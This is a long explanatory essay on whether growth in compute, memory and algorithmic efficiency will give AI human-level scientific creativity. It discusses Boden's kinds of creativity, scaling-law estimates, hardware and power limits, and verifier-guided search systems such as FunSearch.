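# Will more compute, memory and better algorithms give AI human-level scientific creativity?

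## What would human-level scientific creativity in a machine be?

Scientific creativity is the ability to produce scientific ideas that are new, valid and worth having, and it includes choosing what to work on. Giving machines this ability is one of the oldest aims of artificial intelligence. Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) notes that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, the meeting that gave the field its name, listed creativity, invention and discovery among its goals.

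Some researchers expect machines to reach human-level scientific creativity through more computing power, more memory and better algorithms. Others hold that machines lack something these improvements will not supply. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, since researchers use "creative" and "human-level" in more than one sense.

### Language models and their three inputs

The dispute is mostly about large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of text, adjusting the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. In a shorter second stage, they reward answers that people prefer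 or that a computer confirms are correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

Running a trained model, called inference, does not change its weights. The software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools and little human direction, uses the same loop with additions, as Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. The software passes the model's output to a search engine or a code interpreter, puts the result into the next prompt and runs the model again.

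Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Training compute is used to set the model's weights, and inference compute is used each time someone runs the trained model. For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. More recently, gains have increasingly come from the second stage of training and from letting models work longer when people use them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts wrote using evidence from before December 2025.

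Memory refers to three largely separate things. Hardware memory is how much data the chips can hold and how fast it moves to and from the processors. The context window is how much text a model can take into account at once. Persistent memory is what a system keeps and builds on from one session or project to the next. Better chips directly increase hardware memory and make longer context windows practical, whereas persistent memory depends on how engineers design the system.

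Algorithms are the methods developers use to train and run models. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a developer has four times the compute and a better method that needs only a third as much for the same result, the gain equals that of using twelve times the compute with the old method. Forecasters call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency "effective compute".

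### New, valid and worth having

Boden's best-known definition, in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), is that creative ideas are "new, surprising, and valuable". In science, a valuable idea must be both valid and worth having. The sum of two fifty-digit numbers that nobody has added before is new and valid but not worth having.

Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who works out a known theorem unaided has been creative in the first sense. It is hard to tell whether a language model has been creative even in this sense, because the theorem was very probably in its training text, and rediscovery and recall look the same from outside.

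Whether a machine has met the full standard matters beyond science, because a discovery would be unusually good evidence of intelligence. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) argues that exam scores can mislead, since the questions may have been in the training text, and that no test settles disagreements over how good AI art is. If a model predicted an important phenomenon that nobody had predicted before, and a laboratory then found it, the model could not have copied the prediction and the experiment would show that it was correct. The commentary treats a new concept as more conclusive still, meaning an idea that, once explained, makes a person say "I get it now" and build on it. As of June 2025, it reports no such idea from a language model and predicts years of argument, because experts disagree about what is useful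 and even about what is novel.

That caution seems right about worth. An experiment or a proof checker can settle validity, and a literature search can partly settle novelty, but neither can show whether anyone should care about the result. The reasoning also has a gap. A prediction that nobody has made may still follow in one short step from two published facts, and even according to the commentary, such results are easy to produce.

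### Combining, exploring, transforming

Boden sorts creative ideas into three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity works inside an accepted framework and finds out what its rules allow. Boden's main scientific example is BACON, a family of programs dating from the 1970s that searched old experimental measurements for simple mathematical relations. BACON rediscovered Boyle's law of gases, Ohm's law of electric current and Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. Transformational creativity changes the framework itself. August Kekulé opened up a branch of chemistry by proposing that benzene was a ring, a structure ruled out by the view that organic molecules are basically open strings of carbon atoms.

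The kinds of creativity overlap, since even a small change to a rule permits something the old rule forbade. The kind of creativity involved is also a poor guide to how good the work is. Boden says exploration makes up the vast majority of what even historically creative scientists, including Crick and Watson, do.

In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer. Programs could combine ideas endlessly, but none had the knowledge a person uses to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Language models have since acquired something like that knowledge from their training text, and opinion has reversed. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that current agents are capable of combination and exploration but not transformation. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods,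 calls transformational creativity "still elusive", and the van der Schaar Lab at Cambridge reaches much the same conclusion in *Creativity in Machine Learning*.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), a study of more than a million publications, loosely fits this picture. It links scientists' use of AI tools with more new combinations of existing knowledge but fewer new phrases, which are a rough sign of new concepts. These are correlations, and they concern people who use AI, so they are weak evidence of what a model could do alone.

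Franceschelli and Musolesi's reason is that a model samples from a probability model of human language and so stays within the frameworks that humans already have. I doubt this supports their conclusion as strongly as they think.

Darwin's theory also consists of ordinary words in grammatical order, and a long series of likely steps can produce an unlikely result. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that further training might move a model away from the human pattern, and that testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

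### Solving problems and posing them

BACON also did not come up with its own questions, a limit that applies across Boden's three kinds of creativity. Its programmers chose the data and told it to look for mathematical relations, starting with the simplest. Boden writes that such programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Galileo and his successors had to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events at all, which she considers the real breakthrough. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, quoted by Franceschelli and Musolesi, wrote more generally that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution".

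Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, finds the same limit in much newer systems. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are Google DeepMind programs in which a language model proposes solutions and a scoring routine keeps the best. Both search for a kind of object that the problem statement has already named. In his 1936 paper on computation, Alan Turing first had to identify the kind of object to study. He noticed that a human clerk following a rulebook could become a mathematical object, and until then there was nothing to search or score.

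Solving a problem can be transforming, though, and posing one can be merely exploring. Mathematicians before Évariste Galois had already asked why simple formulas solve some equations of the fifth degree and not others. Galois answered by attaching to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions, and his answer led to group theory, the study of a new kind of object. A graduate student who asks whether a known effect persists at a lower temperature poses a new problem without transforming anything.

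### Two bars for "human-level"

A machine reaches working-scientist level if it makes original contributions of the kind a competent researcher makes. It reaches historic-breakthrough level if it produces new concepts as important as relativity or natural selection, which almost no human scientist has done. Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, used to warn against what he called the "superhuman human fallacy", the inference that AI has failed because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence.

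People easily shift from one bar to another. RAND's commentary starts with a claim about the lower bar, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's newest models produced good and useful novel ideas, but then judges it against the work of Darwin, Einstein and Kekulé. Kevin Weil, also of OpenAI, kept to the lower bar in an interview that Slashdot summarised in January 2026, saying that speeding up science does not require "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". In the same month, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argued in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have no mechanism for the kind of reasoning that led Einstein to general relativity. Weil and Zahavy could both be right, because Zahavy's argument concerns the higher bar.

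The bars also differ in how much a failure proves. If a thousand competent physicists worked for a year and none produced a new relativity, nobody would conclude that they lacked creativity, because such theories arrive only a few times a century. For the same reason, AI's failure to produce one so far is weak evidence that it lacks creativity, though the evidence grows stronger as developers run more copies of models that have absorbed most of the literature. Failures at the lower bar are stronger evidence, but they go out of date faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed maths and science problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 have already put that entry in doubt.

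### Three cases

AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Its predictions are new, experiments can check them, and they were valuable enough to earn its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But biologists had posed the problem long before, and RAND's commentary describes the achievement as computation on a difficult, well-understood question with a great deal of data. In Boden's terms, it is exploration. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any working scientist, but it does not choose which problems to work on.

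A disproof of a posed conjecture can be just as clear-cut. Leonhard Euler's eighteenth-century conjecture implied that no four fifth powers of positive whole numbers add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer search that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check the sum, and the result is new, valid and of some interest, but Euler supplied the question and the search needed no new concept. Gangloff puts most headline results of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in this class, where the goal is to find one object with a required property. Other disproofs are harder to classify because finding the counterexample can take a new method, which then deserves more credit than the answer.

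Special relativity belongs at the other end, as transformation at the historic-breakthrough level. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz had already published most of the equations. Einstein derived them from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion and that light has the same speed for all of them. He also gave up the assumption that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. A program that only fitted the measurements might have found Lorentz's equations and missed the theory. In a 1952 letter discussed in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), Einstein wrote that no logical path leads from experience to principles and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. A proposed "Einstein test" would check whether an AI could make such a jump.

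### The scaling argument

The case for expecting growth alone to close the gap has three premises:

1. Compute, memory and algorithmic efficiency will keep growing.
2. The performance of AI systems rises as these inputs grow.
3. Scientific creativity is a performance of that kind.

If all three premises hold, AI systems will reach human-level scientific creativity. Strictly, the argument must also rule out performance that keeps rising but levels off below the human level, and it gives no dates. Most critics dispute the third premise. It is easiest to accept for problems that are already posed and have checkable answers, and hardest for choosing which problems to work on, where there is no score to improve. The best precedent for the scaling argument is combining ideas. The obstacle that Boden described in 2009 was overcome largely by more text and larger models, and nobody had to write rules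 for what makes a combination apt.

Critics name four missing ingredients:

- Concept formation: Zahavy holds that models generalise from data and increasingly carry out proofs, but cannot invent the explanatory ideas from which proofs start.
- Lasting memory: a model's built-in knowledge stops where its training data stops, as Shahhosseini and colleagues note, and using the model adds nothing to its weights.
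- Research taste: someone has to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing.
- Contact with the physical world: Boden reports critics for whom a system gains fundamentally new capacities only through physical interaction with its surroundings.

Engineers can try adding memory and laboratory equipment and measure the difference. Concept formation is harder to argue about because the two sides have lacked a shared definition of Einstein's jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to provide one. It tests whether a model can drop a default answer that the stated constraints rule out, but doesn't address how a model would come to propose those constraints.

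## How fast are compute, memory and algorithms improving, and how long can that last?

The scaling argument depends on continued growth in compute, memory and algorithmic efficiency, all of which have grown quickly for years. Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because AI developers have trained each new model for longer and used a larger share of the world's hardware. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, so training compute will probably grow more slowly over the next decade.

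### Compute

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. In *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all. The plausible range is four to six times a year. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

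Some newer models are probably larger, but the estimates are rougher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation assumes a 300-megawatt site with about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for three months at 40% of full speed. Another forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, uses the same figure, and the two are best treated as one informed guess. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only available figure is a chip count. Nvidia's chief executive said that 100,000 of its processors trained the model, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The total compute also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run.

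Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance partly because companies' own machines grew faster than public ones, and partly because the largest training runs lasted 1.4 times longer each year. The biggest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so developers had some spare capacity.

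Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year by Epoch's figures, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in compute.

### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

Fivefold growth describes the largest models, which are not always the best ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold from each whole-numbered GPT to the next. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5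 than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier.

Scaling still worked for GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the first stage of training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated how much the extra compute should improve its scores, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as estimated, or better. But Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

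By then developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Until about September 2024, post-training, the second stage of training, typically used a hundredth of the compute of pre-training. New methods for training "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, then made extra post-training at least as useful as extra pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to match the result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a large model are slow and expensive, and Epoch thinks competition left no time for them.

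This was partly a one-off gain. Tripling post-training adds almost nothing to the total cost of training while post-training is only 1% of it. But post-training is growing tenfold every four months, according to one estimate that Epoch cites, and at that rate it goes from 1% of pre-training to matching it in eight months. After that, each further tripling costs about as much as scaling always has. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that training runs would start growing again, and they have if the estimate for Mythos is right.

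The final training run also accounts for a shrinking share of AI compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's own training run was smaller. Much of that money pays for experiments, and the largest data center can now do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025). A growing amount of compute also goes to inference, since reasoning models and agents use far more of it per question than earlier chatbots did.

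### Algorithms

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a level of performance and compare how much training compute models needed to reach it in different years. If a model needed 100 units in 2022 and 25 in 2024, efficiency doubled each year. Models from different years rarely reach exactly the same level, so researchers fit a curve through many models and use it to estimate the change. Published estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, mostly because researchers measured different kinds of performance and compared different models.

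Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the simplest kind of performance, how well a model predicts the next word. They took over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula in which prediction error falls as a model gets more weights (*N*) and more training text (*D*). They then let better methods act as if they multiplied both:

*N*ₑff = *N* · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and *D*ₑff = *D* · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

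Here *Y* is the year, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two rates add together. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given error halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, which is a gain of nearly 3 times a year. This estimate leaves out post-training. It also counts better training text as a better algorithm, because the two can't be separated in the data.

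Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included newer skills. They combined scores from 38 tests and 179 models into one capability number, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the amount of capability that more compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they used three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained at several sizes with one recipe. On average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times. The result depends heavily on *k*. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

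The largest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each score on a widely used index of model ability, the paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average.

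These are rates for catching up, which is easier than moving ahead. Once a strong model exists, other developers know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the large one's answers. The estimates also vary widely. In the full post on LessWrong, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the yearly gain is about 30,000 times at one score and 2 times at the next. A critic in the comments blamed two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got gains of 16 and 44 times, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other objections stand. Newer models may be tuned to the tests, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to inference, which this method doesn't count. The author's overall guess is 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

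Prices give a partial check. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes this figure with those effects removed, about a factor of 3 a year, next to Epoch's 8-month halving and a factor of 4 a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three rates are similar, but Epoch's refers to the compute used in pre-training, Gundlach's refers to the cost of running a finished model, and Amodei's is a guess.

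Progress at the frontier matters most for whether machines will become scientifically creative, and the best-supported range for it is a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Catch-up progress mainly affects how many people can afford an ability once it exists.

It is less clear that algorithmic gains will keep arriving steadily. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues credits the transformer with only about 20% of the gain. Part of the disagreement may come from scale. With only 10¹⁵ FLOP of compute, a very small amount, all the innovations together cut the compute needed only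 about 8-fold compared with the older networks. Ho and colleagues treated the transformer's advantage as nearly the same at every scale, so a benefit that grows with compute could show up in their results as steady yearly progress.

### Effective compute

Ho and colleagues calculated that effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, grew about 22 billion times from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million times and algorithmic efficiency about 22,000 times. They warn that no two models in their data differ in algorithmic efficiency by anywhere near 22,000 times, so that figure is an extrapolation.

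The table does the same for the future, with algorithms improving by a factor of 3 a year in the low estimate and 6 in the high one. The lower rows assume that growth in training compute slows to a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate at which sales of AI computing power are growing.

| Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
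| 5× | 3× | 15× | about 50,000× |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | about 800,000× |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | about 3,200× |
| 2.5× | 6× | 15× | about 50,000× |

Multiplying by MIRI's 16 or 60 would be a mistake, because those rates describe how quickly others copy an existing ability. The estimates in the lower rows may also be too high. If many innovations help only large models, and researchers need compute to find new ones, slower growth in compute will slow algorithmic progress too. Even so, 3,200-fold growth in four years is large, though how much it would improve ability is a separate question.

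### Hardware memory

A processor can only work on numbers that have arrived from memory, and for many years processor speed grew faster than memory speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Nvidia's V100 chip of 2017 did about 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read from memory at 0.9 terabytes a second. The H100 of 2022 did about eight times as many operations a second but read from memory less than four times as fast, at 3.35 terabytes a second. Arithmetic speed therefore grew roughly 1.5 times a year, and memory speed 1.3 times.

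The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has stopped widening, at least on Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second for the B200, the H100's successor, which is 2.4 times the H100's. The speed of arithmetic on 8-bit numbers rose by about the same factor. But SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports no improvement in the delay before data starts to arrive.

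Chips can already do arithmetic much faster than they can read from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* analyzes a model with 1.6 trillion weights spread over 20 H100s. To produce one token for one user, the chips need about 0.05 milliseconds for the arithmetic and about 27 milliseconds to read the weights from memory, so they are doing arithmetic only about 0.2% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, because the chips can then use each reading of the weights for all of them.

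Sharing doesn't help with long documents, because each user's text is different. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, so that it need not process the earlier text again. The space they take up is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, a layer is one of the model's successive processing steps, and a head is one of several parallel units inside a layer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, an open model that accepts a million tokens, has 48 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes:

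2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 197 billion bytes, or 197 gigabytes

The model's weights take only about 29 gigabytes, but one long conversation with this fairly small model does not fit on an H100, which holds 80 gigabytes, or a B200, which holds 180. Two B200s could hold it, but would need about 12 milliseconds to reread it all for each new token. The same calculation for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, gives 516 gigabytes, although Meta designed that model for 128,000 tokens.

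Developers can halve these totals by storing each number in one byte, and some designs keep fewer keys and values or discard old ones. With better hardware alone, the practical context window grows only as fast as memory per chip, which rose from 80 to 180 gigabytes in about two years, or 1.5 times a year.

### How long the supply can keep up

Chips, electricity, money and text all limit the growth of training compute. None of them looks likely to stop it before 2030, but together they will probably slow it from 5 times a year towards 2.5 times.

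The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. A developer whose needs grow fivefold a year can meet them by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used under half. If OpenAI doubled its share every year, it would have all of the world's AI compute in about three years, and its rivals are trying to increase their shares too. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but they are also reaching their limit. Epoch AI says overall growth could slow after 2027, once runs stop getting longer.

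Memory chips are part of this shortage. In late 2025 the price of ordinary computer memory rose steeply as manufacturers switched production to the fast memory that AI chips use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* counts about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors at the end of 2025. If each held only the 180 gigabytes of a B200, together they could store about three million of the million-token conversations worked out above, with no room left for any model.

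Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6 times. The larger figure accounts for memory and the links between chips. Demand is growing even faster than this capacity, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Researchers who want an AI to read a whole field's literature at once will probably find it expensive for some years.

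**Electric power.** The power that leading AI supercomputers need has doubled every year, because their computing performance grew 2.5 times a year while their energy efficiency improved 1.34 times. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading machine in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected power to be the main constraint.

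The trend has held so far. Doubling from 300 megawatts gives a little under a gigawatt by late 2026, and Epoch says the largest sites are now approaching a gigawatt and that companies can build a data centre of that scale in about two years. The largest one today, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Computing power at a single site would then a little more than double each year. Developers can use more than one site provides by spreading a training run over several, which eases local limits on power but not national ones.

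Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Three more years at Anthropic's pace would take its spending from about $40 billion a year to $2.5 trillion, around a twelfth of the annual output of the United States. That won't happen unless AI first makes the economy much larger. The big cloud companies that build most of the data centres have increased their capital spending more slowly. It has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, growing roughly 1.6 times a year. A single machine is easier to pay for. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware for the leading 2030 system would cost $200 billion, and they thought companies could probably buy enough chips for it.

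**Training text.** Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch's estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If compute grows fivefold each year and developers increase model size and text at the same rate, they will need about 2.2 times more text each year. By this rough calculation, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years, around 2028. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP will have 4.5 times less text than it should, but does not settle how much this would reduce the benefit of the extra compute.

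Developers can train on text that other models write, and they can shift more compute to post-training, which needs far less text. But post-training needs many tasks with answers that can be scored, and Epoch lists a shortage of them among the reasons training compute might not recover its old growth rate. Mathematics and programming have plenty of such tasks because a proof checker or a test can score an answer within minutes, while scoring one in an experimental science may take weeks of laboratory work.

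## How does more compute turn into discoveries?

The second premise of the scaling argument is that AI systems perform better as compute, memory and algorithmic efficiency grow. More training compute makes each attempt at a problem more likely to succeed, and more inference compute allows more attempts. Both help far more when there is a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right.

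### What training compute buys

Developers follow a training run by watching the model's prediction error. This is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, an error of 3 to about 5%, and an error of zero would mean perfect prediction. The error falls as training compute *C* grows, along a curve that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives as

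*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−α)

*L*∞ is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because some details, such as the name a novelist gives a character, can't always be predicted. The rest is the excess error. *A* sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Halving the excess error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much if α is 0.05.

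Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the exponent at 0.050 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They assumed a floor of zero, so by their figures halving the whole error takes about a million times the compute. Nearly every later study that leaves out the floor also gets about 0.05, according to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Including a floor gives a larger exponent for the error above it, so halving that part takes less compute. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, it would take about a thousand times the compute.

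The curve relating compute to error is reliable enough for planning. OpenAI fitted one that levels off at a minimum error to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of the company's own code.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks the law shows a poor return on compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that if accuracy is one divided by the error, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that fast. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a constant factor but don't change the exponent.

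Ord counts a 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and another from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the 0.05 law, each increase cuts the prediction error by only about a fifth. Yet Ord agrees that each model was noticeably better than the last, and that GPT-3 seemed to grasp concepts GPT-2 did not. Small cuts in error can bring large gains in ability because a long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. If an argument has 100 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets 2% of steps wrong completes it 13% of the time. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1% it succeeds 90% of the time. No formula converts prediction error into mistakes per step, however, so developers can forecast the error well without knowing when a model will manage a particular task.

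Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it shows that scaling is expensive, not that it will fail. If effective compute grows 7.5 to 30 times a year, the range worked out earlier, a million-fold increase takes four to seven years. Ord himself says that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures, and that companies had plenty of room to spend more. He also thinks the poor exponent hints that better learning methods exist, because people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet.

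### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Predicting text teaches a model to imitate what people have written. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model instead writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can learn a method that appears nowhere in its training text.

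Reinforcement learning made it worthwhile for OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, to reason at much greater length. Its scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose with both training and inference compute. Ord's analysis of the published chart, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, found that they rose much more slowly with training compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute.

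Companies could afford this while post-training was still a tiny share of the cost. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning had grown about a million-fold by October 2025. He thought cheap gains would run out after one more tenfold increase, and that developers might then no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Newer training methods may also do better. In a much smaller-scale comparison, one method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Over time, models also need less inference for the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about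 27% in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December.

The relationship between compute and results is still much less certain for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, because the field had no way to predict results comparable to the one for pre-training. They fitted S-shaped curves, which flatten out at the top. Ord's forecast has not held up well so far. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, its researcher Noam Brown credited mostly a more powerful model. But OpenAI has not said how much compute went into that model, so we can't tell from this case what the extra compute contributed.

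### Discovery as search

A model with a small chance of solving a problem can try many times, and a verifier can pick out the successes. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes human creativity similarly, building on Donald Campbell's 1960 idea of "blind variation and selective retention", in which creators produce many ideas without knowing which will work and keep the few that do. Simonton found that the scientists with the largest number of influential papers also tend to have the largest number of ignored ones, as if each paper had roughly the same odds of being influential. An expert's guesses are still far better than a beginner's, so "blind" does not mean random.

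FunSearch ran this process with a language model in 2023. One task was to find the largest set of points in a particular kind of grid with no three in a line. The model wrote short programs that built such sets, and a scoring routine ran each program and counted the points. The software then put the best programs into the next prompt and asked the model for a better one. The best known set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512.

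The scoring matters because it gives credit for partial progress. Suppose a discovery takes four improvements, and each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the next one. Trying all four at once succeeds 1 time in 10,000. If the scoring routine can recognise each improvement, the software keeps it and looks for the next, so finding all four takes 40 attempts on average.

AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, used stronger models and edited much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969.

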